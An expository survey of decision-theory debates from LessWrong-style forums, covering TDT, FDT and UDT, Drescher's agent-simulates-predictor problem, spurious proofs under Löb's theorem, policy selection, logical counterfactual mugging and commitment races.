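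Yudkowsky had already proposed a criterion in 2010. A problem is *decision-determined* if an agent's payoffs, or their probabilities, depend only on what the agent decides, or would decide, in choices it actually faces in the problem, so that all agents who make the same decision face the same payoffs with the same probabilities. Newcomb's problem meets this condition even if the predictor sometimes errs, as long as her error rates are the same for all agents. *Action-determined* problems are a narrower class in which only the actions an agent has already taken can affect its payoff, and no agent can do better on them than a causal agent.

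He then imagines an agent called Gloria, who knows how decisions lead to payoffs in any decision-determined problem and makes the decision with the highest expected payoff. By construction, no agent can systematically do better than Gloria on these problems. He intends a timeless agent to choose as Gloria does whenever it has the same knowledge.

Suppose the predictor simulates Gloria in the two-box problem. If Gloria takes both boxes, so does the simulated Gloria, and the real Gloria gets $1,000. A causal agent that takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. Because the same decision pays different agents different amounts, the problem is not decision-determined, and Gloria's loss doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim.

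This defence counts the simulated Gloria's choice as Gloria's own decision. A causal theorist would say the simulation is a past event that fixed the contents of the box. On that view, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whoever does it, so the problem is action-determined and fair. The two sides therefore disagree about the problem's fairness for the same reason they disagree about Newcomb's problem.

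The causal theorist can also point out that defenders of TDT rejected a similar excuse when causal agents did badly in Newcomb's problem. But a causal agent in that problem could have won the million by predictably taking one box. The timeless agent in the 2012 problem chose the better of its two options, neither of which would have given it $1,001,000.

### Comparing each theory on its own version

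Yudkowsky and Soares also limit their claim for FDT to fair problems, and say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. In a footnote, they consider a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, would act. Fiona always loses this game, while agents that follow CDT or EDT may win it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to Fiona, and suggest comparing her result with a causal agent's result in a game that punishes acting like the causal agent.

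The same comparison is easy to make for the two-box problem:

| Theory of the simulated agent | Timeless agent gets | Causal agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| CDT | $1,000 | $1,000 |

When each agent faces a simulation of its own theory, the timeless agent gets $1,000,000 and the causal agent gets $1,000. In the ten-box problem, no agent can win more than a tenth of the time against a simulation of itself, so a timeless agent that chooses at random does as well as possible. This comparison favours TDT, but it depends on swapping one theory for another in the problem's rules. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general and principled way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

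A version that came up in the comments treats the two theories alike from the start. The predictor tosses a fair coin, simulates a causal agent on heads and a timeless agent on tails, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. A timeless agent takes one box and gets $500,000 on average. A causal agent takes both and gets $501,000. One way to understand this result is as a game between the two theories, in which each theory's recommendation affects the payoffs of both:

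| | Other theory recommends one box | Other theory recommends both |
|---|---|---|
| Own theory recommends one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Own theory recommends both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the other theory recommends, an agent gets $499,000 more if its own theory recommends one box. TDT could eliminate the causal agent's $1,000 lead by recommending both boxes, but then both agents would get only $1,000. So the causal agent's lead is a poor reason to prefer its theory. The lead does show that a theory can get its agent as much as possible without getting it at least as much as every other agent.

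One commenter thought it more useful to ask which of these problems agents will encounter. Another gave the example of a stock-trading program that enters a market where thousands of near-identical copies are already trading. If it can't predict their trades from its own, it will do worse than it could. A different program could profit by anticipating the copies, even if nobody had set out to penalise them.

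### Which programs count as the same

The predictor's announcement is also ambiguous. TDT has no complete formal statement, so "an agent running TDT" could refer to many different programs. One commenter imagined two such programs, Alice and Bob, identical except for a comment in the source code giving the program's name. The comment doesn't affect how the program runs, but each program can read its own code. The predictor reveals that she simulated Alice.

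Alice finds that the simulated code matches hers exactly, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Bob notices that the simulated agent's name differs from his. The simulated Alice was responding to an exact match and Bob is responding to a near match, so he can take both boxes without implying that she did. He gets $1,001,000.

If Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, each finds that the other's code matches their own except for the name. They now have equivalent information, so they make the same choice and cooperate. Another participant objected that Bob was treating Alice's program as his own only when it suited him. The reply was that the programs are equivalent in both games, but Alice and Bob face equivalent situations only in the prisoner's dilemma. In Yudkowsky's terms, Bob choosing boxes and the simulated Alice run the same algorithm but perform different computations.

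A UDT 1.1 policy can include the rule "If the simulated code is exactly mine, take one box; otherwise, take both." Alice loses nothing by following it, and Bob gains $1,000. But if the predictor reveals only that the simulated agent used TDT, Bob knows of no difference between himself and that agent and may himself be the simulation, so he takes one box. Programs that look for differences may also end up cooperating only with exact copies of themselves. Alice and Bob avoid this problem because they describe the difference between them in the same way.

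It is harder to say how much two programs can differ and still count as the same. Several standards are possible:

- **Identical code** is too strict. It would separate Alice from Bob in the prisoner's dilemma, and also two calculators of different designs, which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as computing the same function.
- **The same output on every input** would include a version of TDT that converts dollars to yen before choosing. It would exclude one that behaves differently only when there is a walrus nearby, even if there is no walrus in the problem. No general procedure can determine whether any two given programs meet this standard.
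- **The same output on this input** is too lenient. A program that always prints "one box" would match the timeless agent, but it would print the same thing whatever TDT recommended.

The commenter who came up with the yen and the walrus suggested a better test. The agent should look for a proof that the two programs give the same output in this problem, without first working out what that output is. This would exclude the program that always prints "one box", because the only way to show that it matches TDT is to work out what TDT recommends. The commenter thought such proofs would be extremely hard to find in general, but much easier when the two agents are the same.

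An updateless agent might learn that the predictor simulated a timeless agent. If it assumes that their outputs must match, it takes one box, and the outputs match. If it assumes that the timeless agent's output is independent of its own, it takes both boxes, and the outputs differ. Each assumption fits the result it produces. For a timeless agent running the simulated code, only the first assumption fits, because its output will match the simulation's whatever it assumes.

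The updateless agent has good reason to assume its choice is independent of the simulated agent's. The simulated agent's problem mentions only TDT, so the updateless agent can work out what the simulated agent did before settling its own choice. It can then take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

This is less clear if the two agents share most of their code. A simplified case is a single program with a switch that controls whether it updates on its observations. There is nothing to update on here, so the program runs the same steps at either setting. If it can read its own switch and knows how the simulated program's switch was set, it is in Bob's position and can take both boxes. If it can't read its switch, the setting doesn't affect its reasoning, so both programs will return the same answer and it should take one box.

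An agent may also be unsure whether its output is linked to the simulated agent's. Let q be its probability that, if it took both boxes, the simulated agent would have done so too. Taking one box yields $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected payoff of (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. It should take both only if q is below 0.1 per cent. If the clear box held $500,000 instead of $1,000, it should take both only if q is below 50 per cent.

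## An agent that can work out the prediction before choosing

An agent with more computing power than the predictor can end up poorer than an agent with less. Drescher's "agent simulates predictor" problem, proposed in April 2010, shows this. He credited Wei Dai and others with earlier prisoner's dilemmas that raise the same difficulty. The problem uses the boxes from Newcomb's problem. The predictor can't run the agent, but she knows its decision theory and how much computing power it has, and she forecasts its choice by reasoning about its program. The agent can run the predictor's whole program, so it can learn the forecast before it chooses.

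### A forecast the agent can read

Suppose the agent follows UDT and starts by running the predictor's program. The agent then knows the forecast and, whichever it is, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without running the agent, because she knows it will work out her forecast and treat it as settled. She leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

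An agent too slow to run the predictor's program doesn't know the forecast and can only reason about how the forecast depends on its choice. It takes one box, the predictor foresees this, and the agent gets $1,000,000. The faster agent could do the same only by disregarding the forecast it had correctly worked out.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts a similar game that Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, described in 2011. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can fully simulate the human. A human who knows this can write 9. The agent works out that the human has written 9 and writes 1, because that is the most it can get.

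One critic objected that the predictor in Drescher's problem might as well be a rock, since her forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Drescher agreed that it doesn't in UDT's sense of "depend", but he thought the problem called that sense into question and that UDT's own verdict couldn't settle the matter. The comparison is also weak in one respect, because the predictor, unlike a rock, is affected by which program the agent runs. She fills the box for agents whose programs lead them to one-box in a way she can follow.

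A defender of UDT could call the problem unfair by Yudkowsky's standard, since an agent's payoff depends on more than its decision. An agent that takes one box for reasons too complicated for the predictor to follow may find the box empty. But the predictor isn't singling out a theory, and the agent could have won the million by reasoning more simply.

### UDT as a search for proofs

Slepnev also formalized UDT by replacing Dai's "mathematical intuition" with a search for proofs. The world is a program U that returns a payoff, and the agent is a program A that returns an action. The agent knows both programs and looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = a, then U() = u". It then takes the action for which it has proved the highest u. If the predictor runs a copy of A, there are short proofs that U returns $1,000,000 if A one-boxes and $1,000 if A two-boxes.

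*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a forum post from 2015, applies this model to Drescher's problem. It uses two systems of axioms: Peano arithmetic (PA), which covers the whole numbers, and the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC). ZFC is stronger, and one of the things provable in it is that PA is sound, meaning that everything provable in PA is true. The agent looks for the best payoff first:

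```
for payoff in [1001000, 1000000, 1000, 0]:
    for action in ["one box", "two boxes"]:
        if found_proof("if A() = action, then U() = payoff"):
            return action
return "two boxes"
```

Suppose first that the predictor has the longer search. She goes through the proofs in PA, with no limit on their length, until she finds a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that it takes both. She fills the opaque box only if she finds a proof of one-boxing. The agent checks only ZFC proofs up to some large length N, so it can't follow her search to the end, but it can reason about the result:

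1. If the agent takes one box, PA contains a proof that it does, because the agent's program stops after finitely many steps and a proof can list them all.
2. If the agent takes both boxes, PA contains no proof that it takes one, because PA is sound.
3. The opaque box is therefore full if and only if the agent takes one box.

This gives the agent a short proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof that either action pays $1,001,000, so it takes one box and receives $1,000,000.

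Now suppose the agent has the longer search. The predictor checks ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches all proofs in PA. Because the predictor's search is limited, PA can prove what she will predict by tracing the search step by step. If she fills the box, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and takes both. If she leaves it empty, the agent finds no proof that an action pays $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, then finds a proof that taking both pays $1,000, and again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

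The agent's search can reach these statements in the two arrangements:

| Statement | Predictor has the longer search | Agent has the longer search |
|---|---|---|
| If one box, then $1,000,000 | Provable | Not provable |
| If one box, then $0 | Not provable | Provable |
| If two boxes, then $1,000 | Provable | Provable |
| If two boxes, then $1,001,000 | Not provable | Not provable |

Once the agent can derive the forecast, it loses the statement that made one-boxing attractive and gains a proof that one-boxing pays nothing.

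A commenter on the post partly defends the agent. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so an agent that relies on PA has no guarantee that the predictor reasons correctly, and perhaps such an agent should take both boxes. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves one-boxing pays $0 without also proving that it pays $1,000,000. The defence also doesn't match how the agent chooses, since the agent never considers whether the predictor is reliable.

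Giving the agent more deductive power doesn't help. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* repeats the analysis with oracles, imaginary devices that can answer questions no ordinary program can. The predictor has an oracle that can tell whether any statement is provable in ZFC. The agent has a more powerful oracle but weaker axioms. The predictor again leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both boxes. If they exchange oracles and axioms, the agent takes one box and gets the million. To succeed in this model, the agent needs axioms strong enough to trust the predictor's reasoning and a search too weak to complete that reasoning itself.

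### Proofs about actions the agent won't take

Proof-based UDT has another fault that can appear even without a predictor. In classical logic, "if A() = a, then U() = u" is true whenever A() is not a. An agent that can prove it won't take an action can therefore prove that the action leads to any payoff at all. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger of such *spurious* proofs.

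Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, explains it with an agent that can take either $5 or $10. Suppose the agent knows the order of its own search, and knows that if "taking the $10 pays $0" has a proof, it will find that proof before any other about the $10. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the $5.
2. Then there is a proof that it doesn't take the $10, and so a spurious proof that taking the $10 pays $0.
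3. The agent finds the spurious proof first, compares $5 with $0, and takes the $5.
4. So if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, it takes the $5.

By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, PA can prove φ if it can prove "if φ is provable, then φ". Step 4 has this form, so there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes it. Every proof the agent relies on is valid, but it never discovers what taking the $10 would have paid.

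An outsider could exploit this. *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* discusses a program that searches only for a spurious proof to give to the agent, which then acts on it. If the spurious statement has a proof, the program will find it and the agent's response will make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the proof exists. The spurious proof is valid, so the agent can't protect itself just by checking validity.

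People don't seem to have this trouble. *Addressing decision theory's simulation problem* gives the example of a cook who is almost certain not to touch a hot stove and knows very well what would happen if he did. But his knowledge of stoves doesn't depend on how he decides. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar approach for the agent, which could work out what the payoff would be if some other program took each action in its place. This gives correct answers when payoffs depend only on the action. He doesn't adopt it, because he wants to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves by working out what follows from their own output. A different fix, in *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, drew a related objection from a commenter who thought it amounted to CDT and might fail on the problems that proof-based UDT was meant to solve.

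### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov's remedy was to add a check before the main search. If the agent finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, because the agent would take the action and make the proved statement false. The agent therefore can't derive a spurious payoff by first proving that it won't take the action. Forum members call this check "playing chicken with the universe".

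Benson-Tilsen then asks whether a well-chosen search order could make the check unnecessary. His agent has an oracle for provability in PA. For each action it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that it can prove. He shows that it always records either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. With two actions, and leaving ties aside, the agent takes the worse action exactly when two conditions hold:

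- The worse action's true payoff is higher than the first payoff listed for the better action.
- The first payoff listed for the worse action is also higher than the first payoff listed for the better action.

In the example, if the list for the $5 starts with $5 and the list for the $10 starts with $0, the agent takes the $5. If both lists start with $10, it takes the $10.

A designer who doesn't know the true payoffs can guarantee the best choice only by starting every list with the highest possible payoff. This is another way of playing chicken, because if the agent found a proof that it won't take an action, it could record the highest payoff for that action and so choose it. *A different angle on UDT* uses the same best-first order to avoid harmful spurious proofs.

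Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the remedy has drawbacks. The agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do, and nobody has shown that it would keep the extra check if it could edit its own code. The method also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities, because they can't condition on an action that has probability zero. A rule that makes the agent immediately take any such action may only raise the action's probability to something infinitesimal.

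Even a small positive probability may not be enough. Drescher described an agent choosing between a sure $5 and a risky option that pays $10 unless some statement G is true. The agent can coherently give G a probability of 10 per cent overall but more than 50 per cent supposing it takes the risky option. It then values that option at less than $5 and takes the sure $5, as it expected to.

Choosing the right search order doesn't solve Drescher's predictor problem either. Benson-Tilsen assumes that the payoff depends only on the action, but Drescher's predictor responds to how the agent reasons. The agent in the two-box model searches for the best payoff first and still gets $1,000. Its proof that one-boxing pays $0 isn't spurious, because the agent traces the predictor's program and finds that it leaves the box empty, without relying on any claim about what the agent won't do.

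### Why not updating doesn't help

Refusing to update on observations can't help in Drescher's problem, because the agent has observed nothing relevant. The agent assigns probability 1 to a single world-program from the start. The forecast follows from that program's code, so the agent discovers it while calculating what each option would pay. The agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* would discover it through its mathematical intuition. Choosing a whole policy, as in UDT 1.1, makes no difference because the agent has only one possible input.

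With transparent boxes, an updateless agent evaluates its options using the probabilities it had before looking. The equivalent here is to use the beliefs it had before calculating. But it needs some calculation to know that there is a predictor who rewards one-boxing, and more calculation of the same kind reveals the forecast. An agent that set aside all its conclusions would have no basis for choosing. It has to be *logically updateless*, setting aside some of what it has worked out while using the rest, and Dai's theory has no rule for deciding which conclusions to set aside.

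The agent might notice that completing the long calculation will cost it $999,000. In the proof-based model, however, it can't act on this, because its program takes whichever action has the best proven payoff. To avoid the loss, it would need a further rule about which proofs to use.

### Choosing a policy after a little thought

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, has the agent choose a policy early and keep to it while it goes on thinking. The agent uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, much as traders in a market correct its prices. If the agent will think for n stages in total, it chooses its policy at a much earlier stage, f(n):

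1. Run the inductor for f(n) stages.
2. Use those early beliefs to estimate the expected payoff of each available policy. A policy here is a program that receives the inductor's later beliefs and returns an action.
3. Choose the best policy, apart from occasional experiments.
4. Run the inductor to stage n, give its beliefs to the chosen policy, and take the action that the policy returns.

One of his suggestions for f(n) is log n. With natural logarithms, an agent that thinks for a million stages would choose its policy after about 14.

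In this version of Drescher's problem, the predictor can think for g(n) stages, which is fewer than n but many more than f(n). The agent chooses its policy before it knows the forecast, but it can expect the predictor to work out which policy it chose. A policy of taking one box, whatever the agent later learns, is therefore worth about $1,000,000, and a policy of taking whatever looks best at stage n is worth about $1,000, so the agent chooses the first. By stage n it knows the opaque box is full, and it still leaves the other $1,000 behind.

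The best policy depends on how the predictor responds to uncertainty. If she fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least 95 per cent, the agent should take both boxes about one time in twenty, which earns it about $1,000,050 on average. If she puts in an amount proportional to that probability, the agent should always take one box.

The predictor also has to be able to foresee the agent's experiments. Suppose the agent usually takes one box but occasionally takes both at random, and the predictor can't foresee when. On those occasions the box is full, because the predictor expected the agent to take only one, so the agent gets $1,001,000 and learns to take both every time. Demski makes the experiments look random to the agent at stage f(n), but a predictor who thinks for longer can still foresee them. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, a 2018 proposal,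 also uses predictable experiments to handle problems of this kind, but its author later added a note saying it has major flaws.

The policy method works only if f(n) falls within a suitable range. If the agent waits until it can compute the forecast, it takes both boxes again. If it chooses too early, its beliefs may be so poor that it commits to a bad policy. Demski has no principle for finding the right moment. He calls the method "just a dirty trick", but says it handles more problems than any other he knows.

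In another of his examples, a designer runs an agent only if she can predict that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists, it will plant the flowers. But if its initial axioms or sensory data already let it infer this, it has no chance to choose that early.

Even a well-chosen f(n) doesn't help with a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 5 for staying and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. If it crosses as an experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose that by stage f(n) there is a proof that the agent gets 0 if it crosses. The agent's policy will then be to stay. If it crosses anyway, it must be experimenting, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent does get 0. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true,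 and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. As long as f(n) keeps growing with n, the agent eventually finds the proof and stops crossing except as an experiment.

This argument is less secure than the one about the $5 and the $10. Demski had not checked it in detail, and in the comments Paul Christiano doubted that it works. He asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the inductor's initial wealth favoured crossing. Demski expected that trader to lose everything once the proof appeared, but agreed that someone should check this more thoroughly.

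When the discussion resumed in comments from about 2024, Richard Ngo suggested using a still earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how to choose the policy. Martín Soto replied that extra levels protect the agent from learning too much, but leave more of the decision to a very early and ignorant stage. He considers the general problem unsolvable, because an agent can't identify the information it should ignore without first thinking about it, unless it happens to start with the right prior. Demski would look to people's intuitions about which facts an agent should set aside. An agent may give up control to beings that don't exist if it sets aside too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it sets aside too little.

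### Who receives the gain

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes Drescher's problem from counterfactual mugging. He calls a case *all-upside* if reasoning updatelessly benefits the agent that makes the choice. Drescher's problem is all-upside because an agent that commits to taking one box before working out the prediction gets the million itself. He calls a case *mixed-upside* if the gain goes to another possible self that the agent no longer believes exists, as with the $10,000 in counterfactual mugging.

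One commenter thought that the gain goes to a different possible self in both cases. An agent that has worked out that the box is empty gets nothing by taking only that box. The commenter thought the cases differ in whether the agent's choice can rule out its own situation. If the agent would take one box even after deriving that it is empty, an accurate predictor would not have left it empty, so that situation never arises. But the agent that loses the coin toss exists whether or not it pays. Demski accepted this framing and added that ruling out possibilities is a clear improvement in all-upside cases but a gamble in mixed-upside ones.

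An agent therefore needs to know much less to handle an all-upside case. If the predictor can follow its reasoning, committing to one box is better than taking both, whatever probability the agent initially gave to the box being full. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying is better only if the coin has more than a 1 in 101 chance of landing heads, so the better policy depends on the agent's prior. Demski thinks it may be best to use one method with strong guarantees for all-upside cases and a rougher one for the rest. An earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, handles only all-upside cases, while policy selection handles both kinds to a limited extent.

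Another commenter saw little point in a theory that handles only all-upside cases. The commenter argued that an agent using it would accept an offer to be rewritten before a counterfactual mugging, and so wouldn't keep the theory for long. Demski replied that an agent uncertain about mathematics may be unable to fully meet this demand for consistency, because it would have to be ignorant enough to accept the predictor's gamble yet know enough to understand it.

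## Counterfactual mugging when the coin is a mathematical fact

In counterfactual mugging, a coin toss determines whether the predictor asks for $100 or may pay out $10,000. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The predictor says she has just found this digit to be 8. Because it is even, she asks for $100. If it had been odd, she would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on "even". She would have run the game whatever the digit was, so she isn't using her knowledge of pi to extract money.

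An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has no reason to favour either parity. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950, as with the coin. An agent that has calculated the digit and updated on the result compares losing $100 with losing nothing. In general, if the agent gives probability p to "odd", paying is worth

p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100 = $10,100 × p − $100

which is positive when p is above 1/101. Even an updateful agent should therefore pay if it thinks there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that its calculation went wrong.

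After a coin toss, the other outcome is at least something that could have happened. But if the 10,000th digit of pi is even, no consistent description of a world makes it odd, because the digits follow from the definition of pi. This seems to help the refuser, who already saw no reason to pay for the sake of an unreal branch. Nesov uses the case to argue against the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been different. His original coin was deterministic, so "it could have landed heads" also expressed someone's ignorance.

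### What the agent would do if the digit were odd

The predictor's forecast needs more care than before. Suppose she uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and the agent's program calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. If she simply runs the program, it calculates 5 and pays, so she gives the agent $10,000. If the digit were even, the program would refuse to pay and lose nothing. To someone who doesn't know the digit, the program has an expected value of $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying, even though it never makes the sacrifice that the problem is about.

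Nesov therefore has her edit the program. She replaces the test "is this digit odd?" with the answer "no", runs the altered code, and sees that it doesn't pay, so the agent gets nothing.

Supposing a different digit is easy when the digit enters the program in one place. One commenter asked what an agent would do if the number 1 were even. Nesov replied that an agent's knowledge of a distant digit comes from a single procedure, while the parity of 1 affects almost everything the agent does, so supposing 1 to be even would be much harder but still meaningful. Another commenter asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. The school method gives 38, but someone multiplying in binary might never use the step 3 × 3. The critic concluded that such questions have no objective answer, that each predictor's forecast would depend on her own code, and that no decision procedure could suit every possible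 predictor.

The predictor could instead forecast what the agent would do if someone told it that the digit was even, which only requires running the agent's code on that message. But an agent that checks the digit can tell when the message is false. Dai suggested that the agent should pay even when it calculates that the digit is even, because it can't tell whether the digit really is even or the predictor has altered its code, and so should act as if it doesn't know. Like the reasoning of an agent that might be a simulation, this stops working once the agent can be sure that nobody has altered it.

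### How much mathematics Dai's agent may use

In Dai's scheme, a program for the game might look like this:

```
def P():
    balance = 100
    if digit_of_pi(10000) % 2 == 0:   # even: predictor asks for $100
        if S("even") == "pay":
            balance = balance - 100
    else:                             # odd: predictor may give $10,000
        if predict(S, "even") == "pay":
            balance = balance + 10000
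    return balance
```

With an ordinary coin, the agent had two runs to consider and gave each a weight of one half. This program has only one run. Any uncertainty about what happens in it has to come from the agent's "mathematical intuition", the component that estimates the consequences of each output:

| What the intuition concludes about the digit | S("even") = "pay" | S("even") = "refuse" |
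|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so each parity has probability ½ | $5,050 | $100 |
| It is even | $0 | $100 |

The agent pays in the first row and refuses in the second. *Towards a New Decision Theory* doesn't say which row applies. Dai described maximising expected utility over mathematical uncertainty as a temporary placeholder.

Choosing a whole policy, as in UDT 1.1, doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can calculate the digit without its input. A fast enough agent will have done so, and decided to refuse to pay, before the predictor arrives.

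### Which state of ignorance?

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for always judging from an early state. An AI that can't calculate the millionth digit of pi has to write a program to play the game for it, and the program will have as much computing power as it needs. All that matters about the program is whether it pays when asked, so the AI is in effect choosing whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI takes the bet, so its program must pay even if the digit's parity is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. An agent that never wants to disagree with its earlier self seems to need a fixed "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps whatever it later proves.

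*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) discusses the contrast between a "stupid" agent, which can't calculate the digit and should pay, and a "smart" agent, which can calculate it. A smart agent whose designer gave it a table of digits could object that it has no earlier self that didn't know the digit, and so no such self to agree with.

Setting aside a mathematical fact is also harder than setting aside a coin toss. If an agent disregards its observation of tails, the rest of what it knows usually leaves the result open. If it disregards the fact that the digit is 8, it still has the definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic, which together imply that the digit is 8. To stay ignorant it has to stop reasoning at some point but, as in Drescher's problem, it needs some reasoning to understand the game at all:

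| The agent judges | Probability of "odd" | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Before it can follow the program or compare the sums | No usable estimate | Unknown |
| After it understands the game | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| After a hint of "even" from a source that is right 99.5 per cent of the time | 0.005 | −$49.50 |
| After calculating the digit | 0 | −$100 |

The game gives no reason to prefer the second row, and choosing it because it makes the agent pay would assume that the agent should pay. Demski's method of choosing a policy after a fixed amount of thought does select a row, but which row depends on the order in which the agent happens to do its mathematics.

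The choice can also cause conflict between agents. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), two agents with different goals plan to build an AI that will serve both. They could fix the weights on their goals now, but these will probably look wrong once they know more mathematics. They could instead let the AI work out the weights later. One of the agents proposes a third option, bargaining as if they knew even less than they do.

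### The same question about an ordinary prior

A probability of one half for a tossed coin also reflects a particular state of ignorance. An agent whose prior included the exact force and spin of the toss would already expect tails and would refuse to pay. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, points out that the story usually begins after the coin has landed, and whoever analyses it works back to a prior of one half. The agent still needs a reason to use that prior, but the difficulty is milder than with pi because both results are logically consistent and the agent can ignore the toss without giving up any of its reasoning.

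Demski's example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone with an updateful policy. Let q be the agent's prior probability of being there instead of on Earth, and R the reward. If the agent would face a mugging on Earth, a policy of paying is worth (1 − q) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth q × R. If q is one half, the agent refuses for any reward above $4,950. If q is one in a million, the reward has to exceed about $4.95 billion for the agent to refuse.

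This has the same structure as No-mega, the predictor who pays refusers. Demski adds that agents need broad priors to learn what world they are in, and a broad prior contains many strange worlds. After years on Earth, an updateful agent would have dismissed the lizards, but an updateless agent may still act to please them even though it knows it is on Earth.

Commenters under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objected to this. One noted that an ordinary Bayesian could also avoid apples all its life, if its prior gave a high probability to a god who would reward it after death for doing so. Demski agreed, but said that an updateless agent has both this problem and the Lizard World problem. Another commenter thought that worlds with the opposite rewards would cancel Lizard World out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the danger, though he doubted that everything would cancel. The agent would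 still need a reason to expect its prior to balance that way.

Demski also imagines a predictor who returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000 a week. An updateless agent keeps paying forever, because the calculation is the same each week. After 50 years it has paid about $260,000, and in the other branch it would have received about $26 million. Demski expects many people to lose patience, especially if a digit of pi replaces the coin, though some people didn't. One commenter was happy to keep paying in the coin version but leaned towards never paying in the pi version, because a different digit would contradict other things he knew.

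### The price of staying ignorant

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto treats updating as a matter of degree. Many agents are *partially updateless*: they update on some facts but not others, which places them between an agent that updates on everything and one that commits itself forever. Knowing each fact helps an agent with ordinary decisions, but acting on it breaks the agent's coordination with counterfactual versions of itself.

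Suppose that a quiz host may offer the agent $12,000 for naming the parity of the digit. The agent is equally likely to meet the host or the predictor, and has to settle its policy before it calculates anything:

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Stay ignorant, guess for the host, pay the predictor | $5,475 |
| Calculate, and act on the result with both | $6,000 |
| Calculate, and use the result only with the host | $8,475 |

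Yudkowsky objected to Soto's account, arguing that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. It can learn anything it likes and respond as its earlier self would have wanted, which is the policy in the third row. Soto accepts this for an agent that only wants to maximise expected value under a given prior. But an agent can adopt the third policy only if it has already thought of both the host and the predictor. Real agents can't list their future situations, and one that freezes its prior early may be stuck with any mistakes the prior contains.

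Demski considers a rule he calls *Eventual Learning*. At time t the agent follows UDT, using the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything up to an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. If f(t) were half of t, an agent that learned the result of the toss in week 10 would stop paying in week 20. It could still pay in games with new coins. He doesn't endorse the rule outright, and uses it mainly to show how far UDT is from learning in the usual sense.

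The obvious objection is that an agent following this rule would want to rewrite itself so that it never updated. Demski answers that nobody has proved an updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either. An agent "tiles" if it would build successors that decide as it does. One commenter doubted that UDT tiles, because a later self's choice may be correlated with things the earlier self's choice is not, and the earlier self wouldn't want its successor to act on those correlations. Demski thought a proof could assume there were no such differences, but the commenter considered that a large assumption. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

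### When two agents commit early

An agent may also want to commit before it has thought much about anyone else. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The payoffs to one driver might be:

| | Other swerves | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve | −0.5 | −1 |

A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins if the other driver can still swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does stays safe by swerving whenever the other has committed, but this gives anyone who can predict it a reason to commit.

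Suppose that each driver, before studying the other, thinks there is a 98 per cent chance that the other will give way to a commitment. Daring then has an expected payoff of −0.2, compared with −0.51 for swerving, so both commit and both get −10. Each made the best choice given its prior, but the prior was badly wrong. Exact copies that knew they were copies would avoid the crash, because they would see that their commitments must match. The danger is greatest for agents that predict each other well but decide in different ways.

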